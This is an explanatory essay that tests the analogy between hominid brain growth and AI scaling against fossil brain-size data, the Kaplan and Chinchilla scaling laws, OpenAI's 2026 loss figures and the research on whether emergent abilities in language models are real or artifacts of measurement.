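# Neural scaling laws, emergent abilities and the analogy with hominid brain growth

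## What does hominid brain growth predict about larger AI systems?

Neural scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate an artificial neural network's error to its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used in training. They describe steady improvement. Emergent abilities are skills that larger networks have and smaller ones of the same kind lack, which suggests that improvement is less steady. The brain-scaling argument draws an analogy with biology. Human brains are only three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet humans can do vastly more, so some writers infer that larger AI systems will also gain ability abruptly.

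A *parameter* is one of the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and researchers usually measure a network's size by how many parameters it has. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A *token* is a word or piece of a word, the unit of text that a language model takes in and produces. *Loss* is a language model's average error in predicting the next token, measured in nats (a unit of information) per token, and lower is better. A *threshold effect* is a large change in results that follows from a small, smooth change in some underlying quantity. *Hominid* here means humans and their extinct relatives since the split from the chimpanzee line, whom biologists now call hominins.

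A *discontinuity* is a jump well above the past trend in some quantity. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures such jumps by how many years of progress at the previous rate they equal (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability). Ratings of chess programs, for example, jumped in 2007 by a bit over five years' worth of progress. Jumps of more than ten years seem to be rare in any technology, and AI Impacts had verified only about five. This method needs an existing trend, and a jump from zero to something would equal infinitely many years of progress, so AI Impacts treats those cases separately.

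### Brain sizes and neuron counts

Brains do not fossilise, so anthropologists measure the volume inside the skull. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) compiles the average volume for most known hominid species.

| Species | Dates | Mean volume | Multiple of chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | today | 405 ml | 1.0 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9 to 3.0 million years ago | 446 ml | 1.1 |
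| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | species appears about 2 million years ago | 959 ml | 2.4 |
| *Homo sapiens*, Pleistocene | from 300,000–200,000 to about 12,000 years ago | 1,499 ml | 3.7 |
| *Homo sapiens*, today | today | 1,330 ml | 3.3 |

The oldest candidate hominid, *Sahelanthropus*, lived about seven million years ago and had a brain of 360 to 370 ml, smaller than a chimpanzee's. Nearly all the growth therefore happened in the second half of hominid history.

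Volume is a rough guide to what a brain contains. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) found in *The elephant brain in numbers* that the African elephant's brain, about three times the size of a human's, holds 257 billion neurons, but 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, leaving about six billion elsewhere. Among primates, brain size and neuron count are much closer to proportional. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written on AI and evolution, quoted the exponents in a 2021 discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist whose versions of the argument appear below. With *n* neurons, brain mass grows roughly as *n*^1.6 in rodents and as *n*^1.1 in primates, so ten times the neurons would need a rodent brain about 40 times as heavy, but a primate brain only about 13 times as heavy.

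The human brain has the mass expected of a primate brain with its number of neurons, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues reported in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*. Only the total number of neurons stands out. Herculano-Houzel also directed the study *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons in primate and human evolution* (2016). On its release, she said the cerebral cortex has 16 billion neurons in humans, 9 billion in gorillas and orangutans, and six to seven billion in chimpanzees, which gives humans about two and a half times as many as chimpanzees. Totals for the whole brain are less certain. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) argues that the familiar figure of 86 billion for humans could be anything from 61 to 99 billion. Still, the counts support one premise of the brain-scaling argument, that a human brain is largely an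 ape's brain with more of the same cells.

### Was the growth gradual?

The analogy also requires that brain size was growing smoothly when achievement leapt. If brain size had leapt too, the leap in achievement would be unsurprising and would be little evidence of what smooth growth can do.

Du, Zipkin and colleagues, in *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent* (2018), fitted six statistical models to brain sizes estimated from skulls dated 3.2 to 0.5 million years ago. The models included a gradual trend, a random walk and a long period of little change with a sudden shift. The gradual trend fit much better than the others. Depending on how finely species are divided, 64% or 88% of the growth happened within lineages, and the rest came from larger-brained species appearing and smaller-brained ones dying out. The team also tested whether steady selection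 could explain the pace. Selection of typical strength would have enlarged brains by a factor of 1.2 every 300,000 years, but the fossils show slower growth in every interval except one. They think selection came in bursts separated by pauses, on a scale too fine to detect in the fossil record.

Later studies disagree more about the bursts than about the overall trend. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, pooled 233 specimens and found two phases of growth, from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and from 0.7 million to 10,000 years ago, each after a long standstill. Over the whole series, brain size grew by an average of about 50% per million years. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, used 285 skulls, corrected for body size and shared ancestry,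 and found that brains grew gradually within species, and faster in more recent species. A review from August 2026, Ben-Dor and Barkai's *Through Time and Across Traits*, reconciles these results by arguing that a weak but persistent pressure toward larger brains looks like noise over short periods and like a trend over long ones. Even the fast phases lasted half a million years or more, so brain volume did not jump suddenly, whether or not human achievement did.

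### Size alone

AI Impacts states the simplest version of the argument without endorsing it. If brain size is the main relevant difference between humans and their hominid relatives, then a slightly larger brain produces much more "impressiveness", and once AI systems reach a certain level, more hardware should make them disproportionately better. Variation among living people lends some further support, since brain size correlates with intelligence, and modest differences in intelligence seem to go with large differences in abilities such as devising new theories in physics. However, the correlation between brain size and intelligence is weak. Shulman put it at 0.3 to 0.4 after correction for errors in the mental tests, and held that brain volume accounts for a minority of the genetic influences on cognitive ability.

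The fossil record also fits this version poorly. Australopiths were making stone tools before about 2.8 million years ago, without any accompanying growth in their brains. Tattersall and colleagues consider this toolmaking arguably the most consequential cognitive innovation in human evolution. The review *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* reports that *Homo floresiensis*, a small species from Indonesia, made sophisticated tools with a brain of about 430 ml. The average human brain has shrunk by about 11% since the Pleistocene, while people have gone from foraging to building computers.

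AI Impacts finds the argument weak, partly because natural selection was not optimizing for the things humans excel at and because culture may explain much of the gap. It also objects that if extra hardware were such a cheap way to improve AI, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it by the time AI reached any given level of ability. A discontinuity would then require a sudden opportunity to use more hardware. Steep returns on size alone would not be enough, because increasing size steadily would produce fast but continuous progress.

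### Better algorithms, then bigger brains

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) first argues that the fourfold difference in size between human and chimpanzee brains "tells us very little", because most of the difference between the species almost certainly lies in the brain's algorithms. Organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so if a scaled-up *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to make a human, evolution would probably have produced humans much sooner.

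Yudkowsky concludes from hominid brain growth that better algorithms must have raised the return on each further unit of brain. A human brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy. In a rough evolutionary equilibrium, one more unit of energy should add about as much to fitness in the brain as in the immune system, since otherwise selection would favour animals that moved energy from one to the other. Suppose a mutation then allows the same mental work on 19% of the body's energy. If additional thinking adds little to fitness (perhaps because the animal already outwits the deer it hunts), or if additional neurons add little thinking, selection should shrink the brain and put the saved energy to other uses. Hominid brains grew instead. Economists call this pattern, in which greater efficiency increases total use, the Jevons paradox. For example, more efficient lighting can increase total spending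 on lighting because each unit of money buys more light.

The step is easier to check in symbols, though the notation here is not Yudkowsky's. Let *F*(*b*, *a*) be the fitness from a brain of size *b* with algorithms of quality *a*, and let *c* be the fitness lost by adding one more unit of brain. Under selection, brain size settles where ∂*F*/∂*b* = *c*. If *a* improves and brain size then settles at a higher value, the marginal return ∂*F*/∂*b* at the old size must have risen above *c*.

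This holds only if *c* stayed constant, which there is reason to doubt. Tattersall and colleagues point out that stone tools would have greatly improved the diet that larger brains required, and Herculano-Houzel's group suggests that human ancestors overcame an energy limit that still constrains other apes. If brain tissue became easier to fuel, *c* would fall and brains would grow even without better algorithms or higher returns.

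The inference also assumes that selection for thinking drove the growth. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, built a mathematical model that reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven hominid species without direct selection for brain size. In the model, the brain grows because its size is genetically correlated with ovarian follicles that mature late in development. In July 2026 Hubbe and Harvati, in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, reported that changes in the braincase fit random drift or stability better than gradual directional selection, although their result for the Neanderthal line changed when they regrouped the fossils. These findings make the inference from brain growth to rising returns less secure than it looked in 2013, though they don't show that large brains were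 useless.

Yudkowsky drew modest, mostly qualitative conclusions. Brain size did not increase a hundredfold from *Australopithecus* to humans, which counts against any theory that each equal step in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware. A brain 25% larger than average does not automatically bring superintelligence either, because brains that large already exist. Beyond that the bounds are loose, since the width of the birth canal, rather than anything about thought, may have stopped brain growth. Better hardware can also make better algorithms more useful, and vice versa, so an AI design might take off when someone runs it on vastly more computers, but Yudkowsky saw very little way to estimate the probability of that. There is "no calculable constant threshold" because better algorithms keep changing how useful hardware is.

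### A smooth cause with an abrupt result

The most recent version appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They answer the question *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* with "Probably." Ancestral brains got bigger and better in small steps, but a huge gap in ability opened quickly by evolutionary standards. They take this as evidence of at least one threshold effect in intelligence.

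Their model is nuclear fission. In a pile of uranium, neutrons set off reactions that release more neutrons, and the multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons each one produces. The reaction grows if this factor is above one and dies away if it is below one, although the individual neutrons don't change at that threshold. According to Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, the factor was 1.0006 in the first human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes until the operators shut the pile down.

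Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know what the corresponding quantity is for minds. It could be communication, abstract thought or a mixture of abilities that all had to be good enough at once. They allow that a model three or four times larger might suffice, but also that AI might need a new architecture and a decade of research. Their note on model sizes shows that the ratio alone settles little. OpenAI's language model GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, GPT-3 had 175 billion, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion. That is a thousandfold increase in four years, equivalent to five chimpanzee-to-human steps in a row. This growth does not refute the threshold version, which doesn't specify where the threshold is, because the threshold may still lie ahead.

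Yudkowsky's emphasis changed considerably between 2013 and 2025. In 2013 he attributed most of the human advantage to better algorithms. In the 2021 discussions Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, summarised his position as the view that the key innovation came somewhere between the dinosaurs and some primate or bird, and allowed those lines to scale better. He neither confirmed nor disputed her summary in that exchange. By 2025 he was describing humans as running "a larger and slightly upgraded version of the same hardware". These views can be partly reconciled if the important algorithm came early and the later gains came from size, but in the 2013 paper he specifically doubted that scaling up an *Australopithecus* brain would have been enough.

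### Three curves on which a jump could appear

Machine learning researchers can hold a design fixed and change only its size, which the fossil record does not allow. A jump could then show up in the loss, in test scores, or in what people manage to do with the systems over time. The versions of the analogy differ on which of these would show a jump. Their proponents mostly did not spell out predictions in these terms, so the table is a reconstruction.

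| Version | Loss against scale | Test scores against scale | Practical achievement over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size alone | Falls faster than the earlier trend, if loss is a fair measure of ability | Disproportionate gains from added size | A leap only if size leaps |
| Better algorithms raise returns on size | No break required for a fixed design; better designs gain more from added size | Larger gains from size as designs improve | Acceleration, possibly runaway once AI improves AI |
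| Threshold | Can stay smooth | Can stay smooth or jump | A leap at an unknown point |

Only the size-alone version predicts a break in the first column, and only if loss measures the kind of ability that separates humans from chimpanzees. Shulman said that "huge kinks in loss graphs" would be a sign that Yudkowsky was right, and Yudkowsky agreed that they were more likely on his view. But Shulman was thinking of kinks caused by a sudden discovery, not by an increase in scale.

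In the same discussion, before GPT-4 existed, Yudkowsky also said he would not be greatly surprised if benchmark results followed the graph but the new model still did not seem much smarter than GPT-3 in conversation. Shulman replied that human impressions had tracked the benchmarks well so far and would probably continue to. If Shulman is right, a smooth loss curve is also evidence about practical ability. If impressions can diverge from benchmarks, the curve can still refute the claim that size alone brings outsized gains in prediction, but it can't rule out a threshold in practical ability.

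## Does loss fall smoothly as models grow?

The version of the analogy based on size alone is the easiest to test, because researchers can train the same kind of network at many sizes and look for a break in the loss curve.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. Most were transformers, the design behind the GPT models. Loss followed a power law in parameters, in training tokens and in training compute, as long as neither of the other two was limiting performance. For parameters, the law is *L*(*N*) = (*K*/*N*)^0.076, where *N* is the number of parameters and *K* is a constant that depends on how the text is split into tokens. Multiplying *N* by a given factor therefore cuts loss by the same percentage whatever the starting size.

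| What grows | Exponent | Loss after doubling | Loss after tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% lower | 8% lower |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 6% lower | 10% lower |
| Training compute, spent in the best way | 0.050 | 3% lower | 5% lower |

Kaplan and colleagues tested networks that ranged in size by a factor of about two million, or thirteen triplings, and saw no deviation from the trend at the upper end. At the lower end, single-layer networks departed from the trend, and the plot of loss against compute has a visible lump where one-layer networks give way to two-layer ones. The one conspicuous irregularity therefore came with a change in structure. Above that point structure hardly mattered, as networks with very different ratios of width to depth had losses within a few percent of each other. The team did expect the curve to flatten eventually, since no model can predict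 text perfectly.

### Parameters against training text

According to the 2020 laws, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Many developers did something like this. For example, GPT-3 and Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, were both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), after training over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They found that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion, so with ten times the compute, a model should have about 3.2 times as many parameters and train on about 3.2 times as much text.

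Part of the disagreement came from a training setting. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters, and it normally shrinks on a schedule until the end of the run. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for all its models. Partway through a long schedule the learning rate is still high, so the loss is worse than it would be in a run planned to stop there. Using these losses made short runs look worse than they are. Small compute budgets therefore seemed to need relatively more text, and the amount of text seemed to need to grow less as budgets rose. Hoffmann and colleagues matched each schedule to the length of its run. They also used larger models, because they had noticed a slight curve in the trend that made projections from very small models misleading.

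Their formula for loss has a separate term for each limitation:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

Here *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because language is partly unpredictable. The *A* term is the extra loss from having a finite network, and the *B* term is the extra loss from training it on a finite amount of text. The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28.

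To test the advice, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher with a quarter of the parameters, and it answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on a broad academic exam, against Gopher's 60.0%. Gopher is larger than Chinchilla by about the same ratio as a human brain is larger than a chimpanzee's. A larger model still does better if the amount of training text grows too. But someone who knew only the parameter counts would have picked Gopher as the better model, and we are in a similar position with extinct hominids, for whom brain size is often most of the evidence we have.

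Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the published constants were inaccurate. They recovered 240 data points from the colours of a plot in the 2022 paper and fitted the formula again. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding *β* from 0.2849 to 0.28 had also inflated the data term by about 13%. Used as published, the old constants give an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla was trained on only 20. The corrected constants, *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *B* = 2085.43, *α* = 0.3478 and *β* = 0.3658, give about 20.

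The correction changes the numbers in the formula but not its smooth shape. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fitted badly only for five runs, which used very little text for the size of their models. The more recent comparisons in *Skaling* (2026) also support a smooth curve. The Chinchilla formula accounts for roughly 95% to 99.8% of the variation in loss across several sets of training runs, and a newer formula, also smooth, often does better. The errors grow several times larger in the farthest extrapolations, which is a reason for caution about models far bigger than any in the fit.

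### What a hominid-sized step does to loss

Suppose a developer starts with a model like Chinchilla and triples its parameters, which is a little less than the step from a chimpanzee's brain to a human's. The formula gives these losses, in nats per token:

| Model | Published constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| Triple the parameters, same text | 1.911 | 1.948 |
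| Triple the parameters and the text | 1.867 | 1.923 |
| Unlimited parameters, same text | 1.853 | 1.892 |

Tripling the parameters alone lowers the loss by 0.026 nats, or about 1.3%, with either set of constants. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that their own results varied by roughly 0.02 from one random starting point to another, so at this scale the benefit of a hominid-sized increase in parameters is barely larger than that variation. Tripling the text as well brings the total reduction to 0.069 nats with the published constants and 0.051 with the corrected ones.

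These figures are much smaller than the 8% from the 2020 law because that law has no floor and assumes ample text, whereas a model like Chinchilla is already close to the floor and has a fixed supply of text. Tripling both model size and training text looks better when measured against only the loss above the floor, since it removes 28% to 32% of that loss. But a step of this size isn't disproportionately valuable by any of these measures.

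Either row of the table could be the fairer comparison with hominids. In his 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Shulman suggested that differences in cognitive ability might also come from curiosity, the length of childhood and the motivation to think things through. He thought the biological evidence was compatible with model size, experience and reward all mattering. If human ancestors gained experience as well as neurons, tripling both is closer to what happened.

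Going from GPT-2 to GPT-4 takes between six and seven such triplings, by the unofficial count. With the corrected constants, predicted loss falls from 2.43 to 1.87 between two hypothetical models of those sizes, each trained on 20 tokens of text per parameter. The first tripling accounts for 0.20 of that drop and the last for only 0.024. These figures are rough, because the real GPT-2 and GPT-4 differed in more than size and the larger model is far outside the range of the fit. On this measure, returns to scale shrink steadily, whereas the size-alone version of the analogy depends on them growing, at least for a while.

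### Loss over calendar time

A scaling law compares models built by the same method. Shulman pointed out in 2021 that the experiments had held the architecture fixed, so one could expect GPT-3 to land on the same line as its predecessors. He was fairly confident that the line would hold for another couple of orders of magnitude, but not for another ten. A graph of one company's successive models, however, combines the effects of larger budgets, better methods and better text, and a break in it could come from any of them.

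The kinks in loss graphs that Shulman and Yudkowsky discussed would be breaks of this kind. Shulman had in mind graphs for automated programming or for problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students. The kinks had to come from a local discovery with a much bigger impact than the transformer, rather than from larger inputs.

Yudkowsky accepted this only in part. He doubted that sharp drops in loss required anything very much bigger than the transformer. He also hadn't expected Paul Christiano, whose gradualist view they were comparing with his, to treat such drops as a dividing line. He thought they were more likely on his own view but said that it did not require them. He declined to predict them for the next three years in particular, and expected them to become more probable as AI approached its most dangerous stage.

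Five years later, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's internal loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki, who calls loss log-perplexity, proposed it as a measure that AI companies could use for shared safety standards. The figures cover 13 base models since GPT-3.5, which have learned to predict text but have not yet gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. OpenAI tested them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Because the sample is code, the numbers aren't comparable with Chinchilla's. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and newer models have gone below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

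*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to these figures, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier pace, getting from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.80 would have taken five years.

The slow baseline accounts for some of that contrast. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 equals more than three and a half years of improvement at the earlier average pace, which leaves little for the rest of the period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also sees little difference in this measure between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a steep improvement starting with GPT-5.3. The exception is GPT-4.5, a larger model from the flat period, which scores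 about the same as the later GPT-5.5. Some of the apparent leap was therefore a return to a level that OpenAI had already reached with a larger model.

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a fairly mundane explanation for the rest, pointing out that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its training problems, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements, and then ran a few larger training runs with computing power it already had. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely right, only that it should be the default unless another explanation proves better.

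Pachocki gives more weight to new methods. He thinks a rush of fundamental advances in this stage of training is conceivable as soon as 2027, like the one AI has already brought to mathematics. The two accounts are hard to separate, even in principle. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many better methods help little or not at all in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. If a company adopts such a method while scaling up, the resulting gain can't be credited to either change alone. This is similar to Yudkowsky's 2013 idea that better algorithms raised the return on each additional unit of brain.

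The break could also be partly an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects it and that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. The figures also may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens, which came with GPT-4o. If the newer tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, and uncorrected figures would hide some of the progress before 2026. That would make the earlier slope too flat and the contrast too strong, but it would not explain why loss fell so quickly two years after the switch. Broader indices of AI capability show no matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

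The 2026 break meets part of Shulman's condition. It is large, and it concerns code, although predicting the next token in a company's files isn't the same as solving programming problems. But Shulman also asked for a single discovery bigger than the transformer, with larger inputs ruled out as the cause, and the best-documented explanation combines many modest improvements with larger inputs. A comparison of OpenAI's old and new methods at equal compute would help, but the published graph shows release dates instead. Yudkowsky's looser standard is easier to meet. He deserves some credit for calling sharp drops more likely than the gradualists did, but only a modest amount, because he had also said that his view didn't require them.

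Whatever caused the break, it doesn't support the argument from size alone, because the models on either side of it were built by different methods. In networks of a fixed design, loss has fallen smoothly, with diminishing returns, as the networks grew by a much larger factor than hominid brains did.

We don't know whether hominids would have shown the same pattern, because nobody has a loss curve for them or any other measure of how well *Australopithecus* predicted its surroundings compared with *Homo erectus*. Their loss may have fallen just as smoothly while their achievements leapt. Smooth loss in machines therefore refutes only the version of the analogy that predicts a break in loss, and there could still be a threshold in practical ability. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, responded to OpenAI's graph by saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which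 level of loss.

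## Are emergent abilities real jumps or effects of measurement?

Loss is an average over a large amount of text, so it can fall smoothly while a model's score on one narrow task rises sharply. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares this to weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than for a season. On three-digit addition, for example, GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1% of the time, the 13-billion model 8% and the 175-billion model 80%.

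### Abilities that appear only in large models

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, from several families of models including GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla and Google's LaMDA and PaLM. They argue that an emergent ability could not have been predicted by extrapolating from smaller models' results, because those models lack it altogether. On a graph, scores stay near random guessing up to some scale and then climb well above it.

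On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 scored near zero until it reached 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA until it reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a broad academic exam, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models scored no better than chance on the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was at fault and suggested changing it. Google's PaLM later scored above chance without that change, when it was scaled from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters. Scaling therefore worked, but it took a nearly ninefold increase in size, about the same as two chimpanzee-to-human increases in brain size.

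The scale needed for an ability also depends on how a model is trained. GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to add four- and five-digit numbers. But when researchers trained LaMDA models to write out the intermediate steps, models with as few as 40 million parameters got better at eight-digit addition.

Wei and colleagues recognized that the scoring might be partly responsible for the jumps. A test that gives credit only for a perfect answer can hide gradual progress, and on six of their tasks the loss on the correct answer was already falling in models whose scores were still near chance. They considered this explanation incomplete because abilities also emerged on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long answer.

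### How steady improvement can look like a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of metric explains much more than that. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow. The probability *p* of getting a token right is *e*^(−loss), so it rises smoothly too. If an answer has *n* tokens, the test accepts only perfect answers and errors are independent, the model's score is about *p*^*n*. For answers of ten tokens:

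| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token (nats) | Expected errors per answer | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, scores only if every token is right, and has errors that are independent of each other. Raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 80% removes an average of three errors per answer but adds only 11 points to the score, while raising it from 90% to 99% removes less than one error and adds about 55 points. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not really independent, but curves calculated this way look a lot like the published ones.

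Sparse data makes the jumps look sharper. A model with a true score of 0.1% will usually get zero on a test of 100 questions. There are also few model sizes to compare. The GPT-3 models that the team could query had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The last gap is a factor of 26, equal to about three successive increases the size of the one in hominid brains. With no models in between, a steady rise in score across that gap would look the same as a sudden jump.

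The team tested the explanation in three ways. In one, they gave GPT-3 models two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. The share of perfect answers jumped at the largest model size. But when the team counted how many tokens they had to change to correct each answer, the same outputs showed steady improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance.

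"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also surveyed BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence, and two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed cases. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use those two metrics. LaMDA's results are stronger evidence, because its jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities.

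Finally, the researchers produced apparent emergence in small image networks, where nobody had reported it. As the networks got larger, their error in reconstructing pictures fell steadily. But when the researchers counted the pictures whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, an ability seemed to appear suddenly. They got the same effect by requiring a network to classify several images in a row without a mistake.

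These experiments show that a metric can produce a jump, but they don't show that the underlying improvement is small. A rough calculation, which isn't in the paper, suggests that it can be large. If the score is *p*^*n*, the total loss on an answer is minus the logarithm of the score, whatever *n* is. GPT-3's rise from 8% to 80% on three-digit addition then corresponds to a fall in loss from about 2.5 nats to 0.22, a factor of 11, while its parameters grew by a factor of 13. Under the 2020 scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, the same growth would cut the loss on ordinary text by only 18%. So even on a smooth measure, arithmetic improved far faster than text prediction in general, which the choice of metric doesn't explain.

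Schaeffer put the conclusion more strongly in public than in the paper. He told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper says that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but that language models might still have genuine ones.

### Jumps that remain under smooth metrics

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. On eight tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar exam in Chinese, and a set of math word problems in each language), scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2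 nats and then began to climb.

The tipping point remained when the team measured the probability that a model gave to the right option. The Brier score did improve earlier, which seems to support Schaeffer. But until loss fell to 2.2, the score was no better than 0.75, which a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 25%. Apparently the models were becoming less confident in bad guesses before they had learned any answers. A smooth metric can therefore improve before a model gets better at the task.

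Scores rise gradually after this tipping point, so it is more a bend in the curve than a jump. It also depends on loss rather than size. Models with the same loss did about equally well whatever their size, so a smaller model with more training could reach the same point, much as Chinchilla, trained on more data, outperformed the larger Gopher.

Whether an ability seems to emerge suddenly can also depend on chance. Developers usually train only one large model at each size, so they don't know how different a second attempt would have been. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small models at each of several sizes to add numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determines details such as the starting parameters. The training examples had up to 35 digits and the test examples had 40. At many sizes, the results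 split into a cluster of successes and a cluster of failures. As the models grew, the share of successes rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trained only one model at each size could have seen either a smooth climb or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds.

The two clusters remained when the team replaced exact scores with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer. One change with size really was abrupt, as no runs succeeded until the networks reached three layers, or two attention heads per layer (the parts of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to use). This minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

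Zhao and colleagues found something similar in a real language model, Qwen2.5, with half a billion parameters. They made 80 copies, reset the last attention layer and output layer of each to random values, and retrained them on news text with 10% MMLU questions mixed in. Some copies scored near zero on MMLU and others 25% or more. Guessing earns 25%, so much of this gap comes from learning to answer in the right format. But the copies also formed separate clusters in their loss on MMLU answers, though not in their loss on the training text. A version three times as large, with 1.5 billion parameters, consistently scored around 25% or better with the same mixture. With about the same proportional growth as the hominid brain, the model went from learning a modest skill sometimes to learning it reliably.

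The most detailed evidence about what changes inside a model comes from *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The team used Pythia, a public family of models with saved copies from throughout training, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of digits. The answer was a single token, so there were no probabilities of separate steps to multiply together, and the team tracked the token's probability, a continuous measure. That probability stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next.

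At the same moment, several attention heads stopped spreading their attention almost evenly and began to focus on the relevant tokens. To test whether this caused the jump, the team took the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump and imposed them on the copy of the model from just before it, which recovered most of the missing ability. Larger models made the jump earlier on average and more reliably, and models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the repetition task with all ten seeds.

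These jumps are real, but they happen during training. Model size affects only how soon and how often they happen. The models are also tiny by current standards, and the tasks are very simple. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports another such transition in a network of 3.6 million parameters trained on Shakespeare. Partway through training, the average length of its correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters, with no visible break in the loss. The study used only one size of network, so it doesn't show how scale affects the transition.

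*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, argues that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them, and that researchers still can't tell in general which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms.

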